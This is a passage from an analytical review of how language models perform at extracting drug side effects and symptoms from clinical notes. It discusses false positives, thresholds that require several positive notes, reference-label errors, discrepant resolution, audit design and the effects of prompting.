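The totals match the published averages of 0.797 for recall, 0.445 for precision and 0.968 for specificity. Fever, muscle pain and joint pain account for 9 of the 354 true labels but 126 of the 352 false positives. Precision for these symptoms would have been low even with a higher specificity. At 0.99, for example, GPT-4o would still have wrongly labelled six or seven notes with joint pain while correctly labelling three.

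Overlapping labels explain part of the joint pain result. The list also included arthralgia, the medical word for joint pain, and the annotators used that label for 22 notes. A model that answered yes to both labels for one of those notes would get a hit and a false positive. The overlap can account for at most 22 of the 64 false positives. When the team merged the muscle and joint labels into one group, GPT-4o still wrongly flagged 79 of the 633 notes that had no muscle or joint side effect.

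Merging helped much more with the hormone-related side effects. GPT-4o produced 84 false positives when hypothyroidism, adrenal insufficiency and hypophysitis were counted separately, but it wrongly flagged only 18 notes when they were counted as one group. The errors were therefore mostly confusion between related diagnoses in patients who did have a hormonal side effect. Hypophysitis is inflammation of the pituitary gland, and the damage can cause the other two conditions.

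Neuropathy was an exception to the over-assignment, as GPT-4o missed it in 36 of the 51 notes that recorded it. These were half of all the side effects the model missed. The team attributes many misses to wording not included in the prompt. For example, the models did not connect "liver inflammation" with hepatitis because the phrase was not in the prompt's list of synonyms.

Rarity also distorts comparisons between studies. Bejan and colleagues compared their results with an earlier test of Mistral OpenOrca, a small open model, which had an average F1 of 0.26 on four side effects at one Boston hospital and 0.29 at another. The GPT models averaged between 0.60 and 0.73 on the same side effects or a subset of them. *Enhancing Precision in Detecting Severe Immune-Related Adverse Events*, from cancer.fr, reports that the earlier test covered 7,555 hospital admissions. A review, *Large Language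 Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, gives a sensitivity of about 95%, a specificity of about 94% and a precision of about 15% for what appears to be the same test. By the prevalence formula, those figures imply that only about one admission in 90 involved the side effect in question, whereas every patient in San Francisco had at least one side effect. The difference in F1 is therefore weak evidence of which model reads notes better.

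### One false positive in 264 notes

If one positive note is enough to label a patient, false positives accumulate with the length of the record. Suppose a model wrongly finds a side effect in 1% of the notes of patients who never had it, and its errors are independent. With 264 notes per patient, the chance that it gets every note right for a given patient is 0.99^264, or 0.07, so it would wrongly label 93% of these patients as having had the side effect. With seven notes per patient, as in San Francisco, it would wrongly label 7%.

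An error rate of 1% is low for this task, since GPT-4o wrongly labelled an average of 3.2% of the notes without the side effect across the 17 side effects. If each patient has 264 notes, a model can make only about one such error per 5,000 notes to keep the share of wrongly labelled patients below 5%.

Real errors are not independent, because doctors copy text from one note to the next. A model that misreads a sentence about a past rash will probably misread it again in the next twenty notes that contain it. This concentrates the errors in fewer patients, so the true share of wrongly labelled patients would be lower than 93%. In the extreme case, 1% of the unaffected patients would have an error in every one of their hundreds of notes, and the rest would have none. Only that 1% would be wrongly labelled, but requiring several positive notes would not remove their false labels.

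### Requiring several positive notes

To address this, Bejan and colleagues labeled a Vanderbilt patient with a side effect only if the model had found it in a minimum number of notes. They tried different minimums and kept the one with the best micro-F1 for each model: 6 notes for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 18 for GPT-4o.

Requiring a minimum number of positive notes works very well when errors are independent. In the example with a 1% error rate, requiring two positive notes lowers the share of wrongly labelled patients from 93% to 74%, requiring six lowers it to 5%, and requiring ten nearly eliminates it. The Vanderbilt precision of 0.42 shows how much real errors differ from those in the example.

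Requiring a minimum number of positive notes lowers recall, which was 0.57 at Vanderbilt, compared with 0.86 and 0.92 at the sources where one note was enough. Some of the difference comes from the records, since the San Francisco patients were sicker and their notes probably described the side effects more fully. But GPT-4o's recall on the 667 individual Vanderbilt notes was 0.80, so the minimum probably caused much of the loss. If doctors mention a rash in 20 notes and the model recognises it in each with a probability of 0.8, it will reach 18 positive notes only about one time in five. A rash that cleared up after three visits has almost no chance of reaching 18, while hypothyroidism often needs lifelong treatment and so appears in many notes.

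A single minimum also works poorly for some side effects. At the error rates in the 667 notes, an unaffected patient with 264 notes would average 25 false positives for joint pain, which is above the minimum of 18, but fewer than one for myasthenia gravis. Separate minimums for each side effect would make more sense, but the sample was too small to set them. Only ten of the 100 patients had a rash, the most common side effect, and nine had colitis.

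The minimum is also a fixed number of notes regardless of record length, so a patient with 15 notes can never reach a minimum of 18, while a patient with 2,000 notes can reach it through occasional errors. Another hospital would need to set its own minimum using labelled patients. The published results may overstate performance even at Vanderbilt, because the team chose the minimums using the same 100 patients it used to calculate the scores.

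### What the false positives were

Bejan and colleagues reread 261 notes with false positives. In 186 of them (71%), the event was real but the note gave it another cause or no cause. In 44 (17%), the model had misread the assertion status, for example by treating a possible or hypothetical event as real or by attributing another person's event to the patient. In another 22 (8%), the model had found a true side effect that the annotators missed, as in the note "treated with ipilimumab c/b hypophysitis and colitis" ("c/b" means "complicated by"). The published breakdown does not cover the other nine.

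Mistakes in the reference labels therefore explain little of the low precision. If the same 8% applied to GPT-4o's 352 false positives in the 667 notes, about 30 would be correct, and precision would rise from 0.44 to 0.49. Removing the errors about causes instead would raise it to about 0.74.

These proportions differ from what the earlier discussion of negation and history might suggest. The models mostly recognised that an event had happened to the patient, but then attributed it to the drug named in the prompt.

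### Why causes are harder to extract than events

A model can usually recognise a rash from one phrase, but deciding that a drug caused it means ruling out other explanations, and the information needed may be in another note or a laboratory result, or may not exist. Cancer patients also get fevers from infections, neuropathy from chemotherapy and joint pain from age. This probably explains why GPT-4o had so many false positives for fever and joint pain and just one for myasthenia gravis, which few patients get for other reasons. It doesn't explain the false positives for hypophysitis, which is also rare without these drugs, but GPT-4o may have assigned it to patients with related hormonal problems.

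The models also read only one note at a time, while the annotators could consult the whole chart. For hypothyroidism, the annotators could check, for example, whether thyroid hormone levels had changed during treatment. If a note records only that a patient on immunotherapy has diarrhoea, the correct answer is that the cause is unknown, but the prompt allowed only yes or no.

Doctors also change their diagnoses. A doctor might write on Monday that immune colitis is likely, and on Thursday that a stool test found an infection instead. A model that reads Monday's note correctly will still produce a false positive if one positive note is enough to count the patient as having immune colitis. Requiring several positive notes doesn't solve this if doctors suspected colitis for two weeks and kept recording it.

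In *Trust the Edge, Doubt the Arrow*, Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to extract cause-and-effect pairs from 328,839 discharge summaries. Some pairs, such as chest pain causing abdominal pain, were just two common symptoms that appeared together. The team checked the pairs against diagnosis codes and kept those in which the effect was more common than usual in admissions with the supposed cause. When they repeated the work on an older set of records, only 942 of the 2,318 testable pairs passed. Even pairs that passed may not be causal, because the test measures only association.

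The order of events in the record also doesn't settle which one caused the other. Lan and colleagues compared the causal direction of each pair with SemMedDB, a database of relations that software extracted from medical papers. For the 686 pairs whose diagnosis codes gave a clear order across admissions, that order agreed with the database 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the model's direction agreed 69% of the time. A code's date shows when a doctor recorded a disease, not when it began. SemMedDB contains many errors, so these percentages are approximate. Still, a hospital that filtered out false side effects by checking whether the code came after the first dose would keep many unrelated events and could lose real ones.

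Some diagnoses make the task easier because the cause is part of the definition. CAR-T therapy, which re-engineers a patient's own immune cells to attack cancer, can cause cytokine release syndrome, a severe inflammatory reaction with standard grades. In *Extracting adverse event nature, severity, timelines and resulting interventions from clinical notes*, Guillot, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4 on 50 notes without giving it examples. Its accuracy was 0.97 on the grade of this syndrome but 0.62 on a list of 25 expected side effects, including anaemia and infections. The two people who checked the answers also agreed less about the list (kappa 0.40) than about the grade (kappa 0.96).

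People find causal judgements hard too. In a randomised study by Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, 17 clinical research staff labelled notes of immunotherapy patients with and without a model's help. Without help, their agreement on whether the notes attributed an event to the drug was only 0.22 on one set of notes and 0.42 on another (Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). With the model's suggestions, it rose to 0.86 and 0.75. Their accuracy also improved, from 0.86 to 0.93, but some of the extra agreement may come from reviewers accepting the same suggestion without checking it.

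Language models still have difficulty judging whether a drug caused an event, even with a formal scale. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) cites a test in which biomedical language models applied the Naranjo algorithm, a standard questionnaire for making this judgment. The best combination reached 63.3% agreement on the final classification.

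### Fewer decisions and newer models

Bejan and colleagues did not try few-shot prompting, fine-tuning or any model newer than GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. They had posted a first version of the paper in March 2025, which partly explains the choice of models. They also argued that even models with larger context windows (the amount of text a model can read at once) could not take in all of a patient's notes. This is less of a limit now, because several current models accept a million tokens (words or parts of words), and 264 notes averaging 1,000 tokens each would total about 264,000. But a model that can read all the notes in one prompt may still weigh the evidence in them incorrectly.

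They proposed instead searching the record for relevant passages and giving the model only those, in a single prompt per patient, so that it makes one decision instead of 264. Lu, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework...*, built such a system for skin side effects. It removed duplicated and standard text, retrieved passages by keyword and by meaning, had GPT-4o give an answer, and then used a second prompt to check it. On records from 100 patients, its sensitivity was 0.82 and its specificity 0.88.

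At the Vanderbilt prevalence of 15% for skin side effects, those figures would give a precision of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.66. GPT-4o's F1 for that group in the *irAE-GPT* study was 0.57. The improvement is modest, and the two hospital systems may define a skin side effect differently. Lu and colleagues revised the prompt ten times based on its scores on manually labelled notes, so their figures may be somewhat too high.

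Searching by keyword and dividing a record into periods also leave fewer chances for error. In *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline*, Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for diarrhoea caused by trofinetide, a drug for a rare developmental disorder. Of 26,763 notes, only 2,260 mentioned diarrhoea. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read each one twice, with different prompts, and the system counted a note as positive only if both answers were yes. One positive note was enough to label the patient positive for a six-month period.

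The team compared the results with expert labels for 183 such periods, each with about eight relevant notes. The system found 30 of the 47 periods with diarrhoea and wrongly labelled 12 others, for a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.64. The precision is much higher than the 0.42 at Vanderbilt, although diarrhoea from this drug is far more common than most of the immunotherapy side effects. The system also did not require a minimum number of notes. Asking twice and requiring both answers to agree contributed little. In a test with an earlier version of the prompt, it changed the result for only two of the 183 periods compared with the better prompt alone. Both prompts went to the same model, which probably repeated many of its own mistakes.

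Palacios and colleagues attribute all 29 errors to causes other than misreading. In 14 cases the model and the experts seem to have used different thresholds for how severe the diarrhoea had to be, in 12 the evidence was in a neighbouring six-month period, and in three it was missing from the notes. But they sorted the errors by a rule, without rereading the notes, so some could be misreadings. They had also chosen the prompt using the same 183 periods.

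Gallifant and colleagues simplified the question of cause by having their system report whether the doctor who wrote the note attributed the side effect to immunotherapy, so the model doesn't need to judge the cause itself. The system uses GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, to check one note at a time for six side effects. It runs the detection step three times, and another prompt settles any disagreement. On 263 notes, its F1 was 0.92 both for detecting current side effects and for identifying the doctor's attribution. With a single run, the F1 for detection was 0.78.

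The researchers compare their detection score with the 0.50 to 0.57 in the *irAE-GPT* study, but warn that the notes were different. The measures also differ, because their F1 averages in the easier score for notes without the side effect, as does the first-stage score that Dalmia and colleagues reported for GPT-5.2, while GPT-4o's F1 of 0.57 excludes it. Over three months of new notes, the system's average F1 across severity, attribution and certainty was 0.72 for current events and 0.79 for past ones.

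## What reviewers find when they reread the false positives

In every precision figure so far, a label counts as wrong if it is missing from the reference labels. Annotators also make mistakes, so several teams have reread the disputed passages to see whether the model or the annotators were right. Only 22 of the 261 notes that Bejan and colleagues reread contained a true side effect that the annotators had missed, but other teams have traced half or more of the false positives to errors in the reference labels. Published precision is therefore probably too low in many studies. It is hard to tell by how much, because rereading only the false positives can raise precision but never lower it.

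### GPT-5.2 on multiple sclerosis notes

Hier and colleagues drew their 100 notes at random from 4,617 neurology progress notes on multiple sclerosis patients at the University of Illinois Hospital. In their test, published in May 2026, GPT-5.2 received the same written definitions of the 17 categories as the annotators, with no worked examples, and had to support its answers with excerpts from the note.

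| Labels from | Labels assigned | False positives | Misses | Macro-precision | Macro-recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 345 | 83 | 22 | 0.734 | 0.921 |
| Pre-medical student | 279 | 44 | 49 | 0.779 | 0.797 |
| Senior neurologist | 242 | 15 | 57 | 0.920 | 0.776 |

Hier and colleagues do not report error counts for the student or the neurologist, but the paper's agreement figures imply 93 for the student and 72 for the neurologist. GPT-5.2 made 105 errors. Most of them were additions, while most of the neurologist's were omissions.

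The comparison favours the two people. Where they agreed, their answer became the reference label, so any mistake they shared was counted as correct. The neurologist also settled their disagreements.

The other automatic systems did worse than GPT-5.2. Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model that the team ran on its own computer, had a precision of 0.599 and a recall of 0.852. ClinPhen, a rule-based program that matches phrases to standard medical terms and skips negated ones, was almost as precise as GPT-5.2 (0.723) but had a recall of only 0.587. The encoder model trained on 80 notes came last, with a precision of 0.156 and a recall of 0.238.

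Hier and colleagues then reread the passages behind all 83 false positives.

| Verdict | Count | Example from a note | Category assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label probably valid | 45 | "Spastic paraparesis" | Weakness, spasticity |
| Symptom denied or resolved | 16 | "No ataxia" | Ataxia |
| Weak inference from indirect evidence | 12 | "On waiting list for therapist" | Psychiatric |
| Past symptom taken as present | 6 | "Depression in past" | Psychiatric |
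| Symptom inferred from a drug | 4 | "Baclofen prescribed" | Spasticity |

Spastic paraparesis means partial paralysis of the legs with stiff muscles, so both labels follow from the term. The annotators had missed at least one of them.

Of the 38 real errors, 22 were mistakes of assertion status and 16 were inferences that the note did not support. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, surprisingly still misread phrases like "No ataxia". Neurologists routinely list normal findings, so its 16 misread negations in 100 long notes may be a small fraction of the negations it read. Hier and colleagues suggest testing a rule against inferring symptoms from drugs, which would have removed at most four of the 83 false positives.

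The extra labels were concentrated in loosely defined categories. GPT-5.2 marked psychiatric symptoms in 29 notes, compared with 15 for the student and 13 for the neurologist. It marked pain in 42 notes, compared with 26 for the student and 27 for the neurologist. In these two categories, GPT-5.2 assigned at least 20 labels that neither person did.

If all 45 probably valid labels counted as correct, GPT-5.2's precision over all its labels would rise from 0.76 to 0.89. Hier and colleagues left the reference labels and published scores unchanged, and used the review only to describe the errors.

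### Medical students reread symptoms, drugs and diseases

Vedula, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report a larger review in *Distilling Large Language Models for Efficient Clinical Information Extraction*. They labeled text with general-purpose models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and trained small encoders on it. They tested the encoders on drug names in 202 discharge summaries, symptoms in 35 cancer notes, and diseases in 100 research abstracts.

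For each task, two fourth-year medical students reread a random sample of about 170 disagreements between the model and the reference, including false positives and misses. They marked each of the model's answers as correct, incorrect, or partly correct if it overlapped with the right phrase without matching it. Both students judged 90 of the disagreements in each task, and their agreement was high for diseases (kappa 0.88) and drugs (0.86) and lower for symptoms (0.67).

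| Task | False positives reread | Model correct | Partly correct | Model incorrect | Misses reread | Model correct | Partly correct | Model incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 78 | 82% | 15% | 3% | 91 | 2% | 16% | 81% |
| Diseases | 120 | 73% | 20% | 7% | 49 | 4% | 39% | 57% |
| Drugs | 116 | 63% | 13% | 24% | 57 | 21% | 14% | 65% |

The students attributed most of the false positives, but few of the misses, to errors in the reference. Annotators who overlook things in long documents would produce this pattern, and the neurologist in the multiple sclerosis study overlooked 57 findings. Reference errors can also create apparent misses. A fifth of the missed drugs should not have been in the reference, and the section-header rule in the CLIP discharge notes probably created apparent misses too.

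Vedula and colleagues conclude that their published precision may be a lower bound. For symptoms, the best-scoring labels came from combining two general-purpose models and had a precision of 0.78. If 82% of the labels counted as false positives were correct, the precision would be 0.96.

That figure deserves caution because it depends on the task where the two students agreed least. The prompt also told the models to list symptoms that the patient denied, so GPT-5.2's most common mistake would have counted as a correct answer here. The students reviewed the "best-performing models" for each task, and encoders trained on human labels had the highest F1 scores for drugs and diseases. Those two rows may not describe general-purpose models at all, although they are still evidence about the reference labels.

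Some of the real errors were crude. One model took "Bilateral injected sclera" to mention a drug, but "injected" here means that the whites of the eyes are bloodshot.

### When the reference is a registry

Hospital registries can be a weaker reference than labels made for a study, because staff often record only confirmed events and may never see the note that confirms one. Routine research records have similar faults. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* compares the form entries a language model made from radiotherapy notes with routinely recorded data. A manual review found that about 7.5% of the recorded data in the test set did not match the reviewed values.

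*Longitudinal Language-Model Reasoning Enables Automated Labeling of Lung Cancer Recurrence* (Hoelzle, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) used a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to find recurrences in the notes of 398 lung cancer patients who had had surgery. Two runs on different types of notes produced 134 false positives when checked against the cancer registry. A computer scientist and a trained analyst attributed 38 of them to clear model errors and passed the other 96 to a thoracic radiologist, who reviewed the available scans. In 64 cases (47.8% of the 134), the radiologist concluded that the recurrence was real and the registry had missed it. The other 32 arose from the study's definitions and records, for example when the same recurrence was counted twice.

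After Hoelzle and colleagues corrected the registry labels, the model's F1 for identifying patients with a recurrence rose from 0.73 to 0.85 on inpatient notes. Only the analyst and the computer scientist reviewed the 39 misses, and they did so without scans. The reviewer best able to overrule the registry therefore saw only cases where overruling it would improve the model's score.

In *RadOnc-GPT*, Holmes, Hao and colleagues (2025) at the Mayo Clinic used a system based on GPT-4o to search the records of 395 radiotherapy patients for cancer recurrence or for bone death in the jaw, a late effect of radiation. The system disagreed with the reference on 48 patients, with 39 false positives and nine misses. Specialists reread all 48 and attributed 30 to errors in the reference and 13 to errors by the model. The evidence was insufficient to decide the other five. After this review, precision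 rose from 0.74 to 0.90 and recall from 0.93 to 0.97. One specialist judged each group of patients, and nobody rechecked the 347 patients on whom the model and the reference agreed.

### Why the shares differ so much

The share of false positives that reviewers judged valid was 54% for GPT-5.2, up to 82% in the study by Vedula and colleagues, and 8% in the study of immunotherapy side effects. In *Better Generalizing to Unseen Concepts* (2026), which studied biomedical text rather than clinical notes, reviewers found that 17% of 104 apparent false positives were valid and missing from the reference. In another 57%, the model claimed more than the evidence supported, for example by treating a partial clue as evidence of a broader process.

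Much of this range probably comes from how much judgement a label requires. If the task is to list every symptom mentioned, an extra label from the model usually matches a symptom in the note that the annotator missed. If the task is to decide whether a drug caused a symptom, the note may support the symptom but not the cause. Bejan and colleagues' annotators had also spent years on their charts and could consult laboratory results, so they probably missed less than someone reading a note once.

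A hospital therefore can't apply another study's correction to its own results. Using the 82% figure from symptom lists for a task about causes would count most of the model's real errors as correct answers.

### Invented text

Hier and colleagues found no clear case of invented evidence among GPT-5.2's 83 false positives. Older models were much less reliable. In *Clinical Information Extraction From Notes of Veterans With Lymphoid Malignancies*, He, Moldenhauer and colleagues (2025) tested two general-purpose models on the notes of American veterans with blood cancers, without giving the models any examples. Google's FLAN-T5, from 2022, found 16 of 137 mentions of performance status (a score for how well a patient manages daily activities) and 263 of 1,347 mentions of a diagnosis. The team checked a sample of FLAN-T5's errors and found snippets of text that were not in the notes. Meta's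 Llama 2 had trouble following the instructions at all.

The team gives no count of the invented snippets, so the rate is unknown. It abandoned both models and wrote search rules instead. For performance status, the rules reached an F1 of 0.96 on one set of notes and 0.90 on another. They could not invent text, but they initially produced false positives by matching unticked boxes on forms, such as "[ ] Multiple Myeloma".

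Newer small models still invent some things. In the lung cancer study, Qwen3-4B invented a confirmed recurrence in two of the 134 false positives and gave a real event the date of an unrelated note in eight.

Supporting quotations can be unreliable even when the label is right. Before choosing Qwen3-4B, Hoelzle and colleagues asked eight open models to copy a lung cancer screening category from radiology reports and quote the evidence. Every model that could produce the required format got every category right. But the quotation was not in the report word for word, or did not match the category, in 9% of Qwen3-4B's answers and 25% of Llama-3.1-8B's. So reviewers who judge a label by the model's quotation need to check the quotation against the note, as Hier and colleagues did.

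### Rechecking only the disagreements

Suppose a model and the reference agree on T positive labels, and the model assigns F more that the reference lacks. The published precision is T / (T + F). If reviewers accept v of the extra labels, precision rises to (T + v) / (T + F). Some of the T agreed labels may be wrong too, but nobody has reread them. If w of them are wrong, the correct figure is:

precision = (T + v − w) / (T + F)

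GPT-5.2 had 262 true positives and 83 false positives, and reviewers judged 45 of the false positives to be correct. Counting those 45 as correct raises precision from 0.76 to 0.89, but this assumes that all 262 true positives are right. If 5% of them were wrong, or about 13, precision would be 0.85. If 17% were wrong, the two corrections would cancel out and precision would stay at 0.76. An error rate that high seems unlikely for labels that a person and a strong model both assigned, but none of them were checked, so the true rate is unknown.

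The FDA calls this practice "discrepant resolution" and advises makers of medical tests not to calculate accuracy from it. According to its guidance, rechecking only the disagreements can show whether the test or the comparison method is right more often, but not by how much. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity without also rechecking some of the cases on which the two agree. An analysis of laboratory tests, *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the practice usually makes a test look better than it is.

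Errors can be common among accepted labels that nobody has checked. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) describes a language model that judged whether texts written by other models disclosed a sensitive diagnosis. A person labelled a random sample of 300 texts without seeing the model's verdicts. Of the model's 51 positive verdicts, 19 were false, and 15 of those rested on symptoms alone. The model had also made the reference labels for the study's patients. An annotator reread the 186 positive reference labels that rested only on symptoms and found that 118 were wrong. These were the weakest labels, and no human annotator had helped make them, so the error rate should be much lower where a person and a model agree.

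The student and the neurologist who annotated the multiple sclerosis notes sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. The published agreement figures imply that both had independently answered no for at least 56 of GPT-5.2's 83 false positives. Adjudication covered only their disagreements, so nobody looked at these passages again until the model flagged them. Reviewers judged 45 of the 83 valid, so both annotators must have overlooked at least 18 of those findings. The model presumably missed some findings that both annotators also missed. Those would be among the 1,333 decisions where GPT-5.2 and the reference both answered no, and counting them would lower recall for the model and both annotators.

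Hier and colleagues did not reread GPT-5.2's 22 misses, because the model had given no evidence for the labels it left out. Rereading them could only have lowered the model's error count, and the results from Vedula and colleagues suggest that it would not have fallen by much.

### Seeing the model's evidence first

Hier and colleagues do not describe any blinding. Their reviewers started from labels that they knew GPT-5.2 had assigned, and they saw the excerpt it gave to support each one. An excerpt helps a reviewer find a passage that an annotator overlooked, but it also presents the passage as evidence for a particular answer.

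Such suggestions can have a large effect. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labeled text, and those who saw a language model's suggested labels often adopted them. The model's F1 on some categories was up to 0.56 higher when scored against their labels than against labels from people who had seen no suggestions. The tasks were subjective and the annotators were not medical experts, so a neurologist reading "No ataxia" would be much harder to sway. Deciding whether a label is a weak inference or probably valid is more open to influence, and GPT-5.2's false positives included 12 judged weak inferences and 45 judged probably valid. If a stricter reviewer had rejected 15 of the 45, precision would be 0.85 instead of 0.89, even before any check of the agreed labels.

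### What a fair audit would need

A fair audit of the multiple sclerosis notes would cover all 1,700 decisions, not just the 83 false positives. Reviewers could reread all 105 disagreements between GPT-5.2 and the reference, plus random samples of 100 of the 262 labels on which the two agreed and 200 of the 1,333 decisions on which both answered no. They would then scale up the errors found in each sample. Two overlooked findings among the 200 would imply about 13 among the 1,333, which would lower recall from 0.93 to about 0.90. Even if the reviewers found none, about 20 could remain, because 0 out of 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%.

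The decisions should be in random order, and reviewers should not know which group each one came from or what the model answered. This blinding is practical. In *Who labels best?*, a study of CT reports, two radiologists who could not see any model's output settled the doubtful reference values. As a compromise, annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of text classification outside medicine, saw the model's output only after giving their own answer. An audit could likewise show reviewers the supporting excerpts only after they had answered, then let them answer again and record both answers. Reviewers could then still pick up findings they had overlooked, and the changes between the two answers would show how much the excerpts had influenced them.

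The reviewers should not have made the original labels, and at least two should judge each case so the audit can report their agreement. They also need written rules before they start. Whether "Depression in past" counts as a psychiatric symptom depends on what the researchers want to know, and a reviewer who decides after seeing the model's answer can easily change the criteria.

Some notes do not contain enough evidence for a reviewer to decide. Holmes and colleagues excluded patients with such notes from their revised scores, but the FDA warns that discarding unclear results is likely to bias the scores. It suggests, as one option, reporting two sets of scores, one that counts the unclear results as positive and one that counts them as negative.

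In the audit of the multiple sclerosis notes, each reviewer would make 405 decisions, about a quarter of the 1,700 that each annotator originally made. Reading time would fall by a smaller proportion, because a reviewer has to read a whole note to confirm that it never mentions a symptom.

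## What examples and better prompts change

If a hospital reviews its model's false positives and finds that many are real errors, it can try changing the prompt before paying for training data. It can reword the instructions, add worked examples, include the annotators' written rules, ask for a quotation to support each label, or run a second prompt that checks the first answer. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, written rules and checks of quoted evidence raised precision the most. Worked examples raised recall more consistently than precision.

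### Early experiments with wording

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Prompting Strategies for Large Language Models*, Sivarajkumar, Kelley and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, Gemini and Llama 2 on the same five kinds of task Agrawal and colleagues used. They compared a plain instruction, a sentence with a blank to fill in, a prompt that anticipates the next question, step-by-step reasoning, and "heuristic" prompts containing rules for the task. They also took a majority vote over the answers from the different prompts.

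Prompt wording made a large difference to these models. GPT-3.5's accuracy at identifying what a pronoun refers to was 0.60 with the fill-in-the-blank prompt and 0.94 with either rules or step-by-step reasoning. The majority vote never beat the best single prompt. Adding two worked examples to GPT-3.5's prompt beat every prompt without examples on only one task, extracting treatments from trial abstracts (0.96 against 0.94). On abbreviations, the examples lowered accuracy to 0.82, compared with 0.96 for the rules alone.

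The tests were small (the one on abbreviations used only 55 notes), and the models are now outdated. The tests measured only accuracy, so the effect on false positives is unknown.

### What an example can convey

A worked example shows the output format, which probably accounts for part of the large gains from five examples in BRIDGE. It also shows where an extracted phrase should begin and end. In one corpus of texts about rare diseases, a document describes "a rare, inherited, blood platelet disorder", and the expected answer includes "inherited" but leaves out "rare". A model can't infer that from an instruction to list diseases.

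Examples can also convey local labelling rules, but only partly. Another document in the same corpus lists vomiting, refusal to eat, progressive lethargy and coma in affected children. The reference labels count only refusal to eat and progressive lethargy as symptoms. The usual distinction between symptoms and signs doesn't explain this, because other people can observe a refusal to eat as easily as vomiting. An example shows the model how to label these four findings but doesn't give it a rule for the next list.

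A handful of examples can't cover rare variants either. The Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of abnormal findings, has well over 10,000 terms, so six examples will show almost none of them. A few examples also can't cover every kind of absence. A note may mention a finding that the patient denies, had years ago, or is only at risk of, one that a relative has, or one that the patient seems to have only because of a drug on the medication list. Showing each of those five cases for each of the 17 categories in the multiple sclerosis study would take 85 examples. The prompts in the psychiatric study included no examples of absence, and precision fell or did not change in several of its models.

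### Rules and examples in the rare-disease study

*Leveraging large language models for rare disease named entity recognition* (Xi, Deng and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on RareDis, a corpus of 1,041 documents from the National Organization for Rare Disorders. The documents describe diseases rather than individual patients, so they lack many of the difficulties of clinical notes. Experts had marked the rare diseases, other diseases, signs and symptoms in them. Xi and colleagues ran a separate prompt for each type on 208 test documents and counted only exact matches as correct.

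They started with a basic prompt that named the task and the output format. They then added a definition of the type, and finally a rule against a common confusion, such as "Only output symptoms, not signs". The table compares the basic prompt with the full one, both without worked examples.

| Type | Basic prompt, precision | Basic prompt, recall | Full prompt, precision | Full prompt, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
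| Rare disease | 0.914 | 0.463 | 0.897 | 0.576 |
| Disease | 0.230 | 0.282 | 0.545 | 0.221 |
| Sign | 0.426 | 0.362 | 0.377 | 0.221 |
| Symptom | 0.048 | 0.653 | 0.142 | 0.612 |

The rule against listing rare diseases as ordinary diseases more than doubled precision for diseases but lowered recall somewhat. For signs, the definition and the rule lowered both precision and recall. For symptoms, the published figures imply that the test documents contained 49 distinct symptoms. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o found 32 of these and added roughly 630 false ones. With the full prompt, it found 30 and added 182. The full prompt removed more than two thirds of the false positives but still left about six for every correct answer.

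Xi and colleagues then added between one and 16 worked examples to the full prompt, chosen in three ways. The first method chose examples at random. The second converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picked the training documents closest to the test document. The third grouped similar test documents and gave each group a shared set of examples, which requires fewer labelled documents overall.

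| Type | Best F1 without examples | Best F1 with examples | GPT-4o-mini, task fine-tuned | BioClinicalBERT, task fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease | 0.702 | 0.776 | 0.837 | 0.704 |
| Disease | 0.314 | 0.518 | 0.702 | 0.491 |
| Sign | 0.392 | 0.478 | 0.541 | 0.538 |
| Symptom | 0.230 | 0.223 | 0.614 | 0.648 |

The F1 for rare diseases reached 0.760 with four examples and peaked at about eight. Scores for diseases levelled off between four and eight examples, and scores for signs after about eight. Examples chosen by similarity worked better than random ones, which barely improved the score for diseases. A query about rare diseases cost 0.19 cents without examples and 0.64 cents with four. Further examples raised the cost and added little else.

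The prompted scores are somewhat optimistic, because each is the best of many configurations on the test documents. Even so, a small general model fine-tuned on the 729 training documents scored higher than the best prompt for every type. The scores for the encoder, BioClinicalBERT, come from an earlier study.

Symptom extraction did not improve with any number of examples. The best result, with 14 examples, corresponds to 33 correct symptoms and about 213 false ones, so the examples added three correct symptoms and about 30 false ones. The training documents contain only 319 symptom mentions, so more than half of the documents have no symptom. Unless Xi and colleagues filtered those documents out, many of the examples had "none" as the correct answer, and the model still assigned too many symptoms.

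Of the 182 false symptoms extracted without examples in the prompt, annotators had marked 101 as signs. Removing all 101 would raise precision only from 0.14 to 0.27. Xi and colleagues suggest dropping any symptom that the model also lists as a sign in the same document, but without examples GPT-4o found at most 36% of the signs, so this filter would miss many of these errors. They also suggest adding signs to the symptom prompt as negative examples, or using a second prompt to verify each symptom, but they tested neither.

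One study tested whether GPT-4o lacked medical knowledge by adding short disease definitions from Orphanet, a rare-disease database, to the prompt. Only 13 of 48 scores improved, most of them slightly. When the prompt contained no examples, adding two definitions lowered F1 for rare diseases by 0.108. The model seems to have lacked knowledge of the corpus's labelling conventions more than facts about the diseases.

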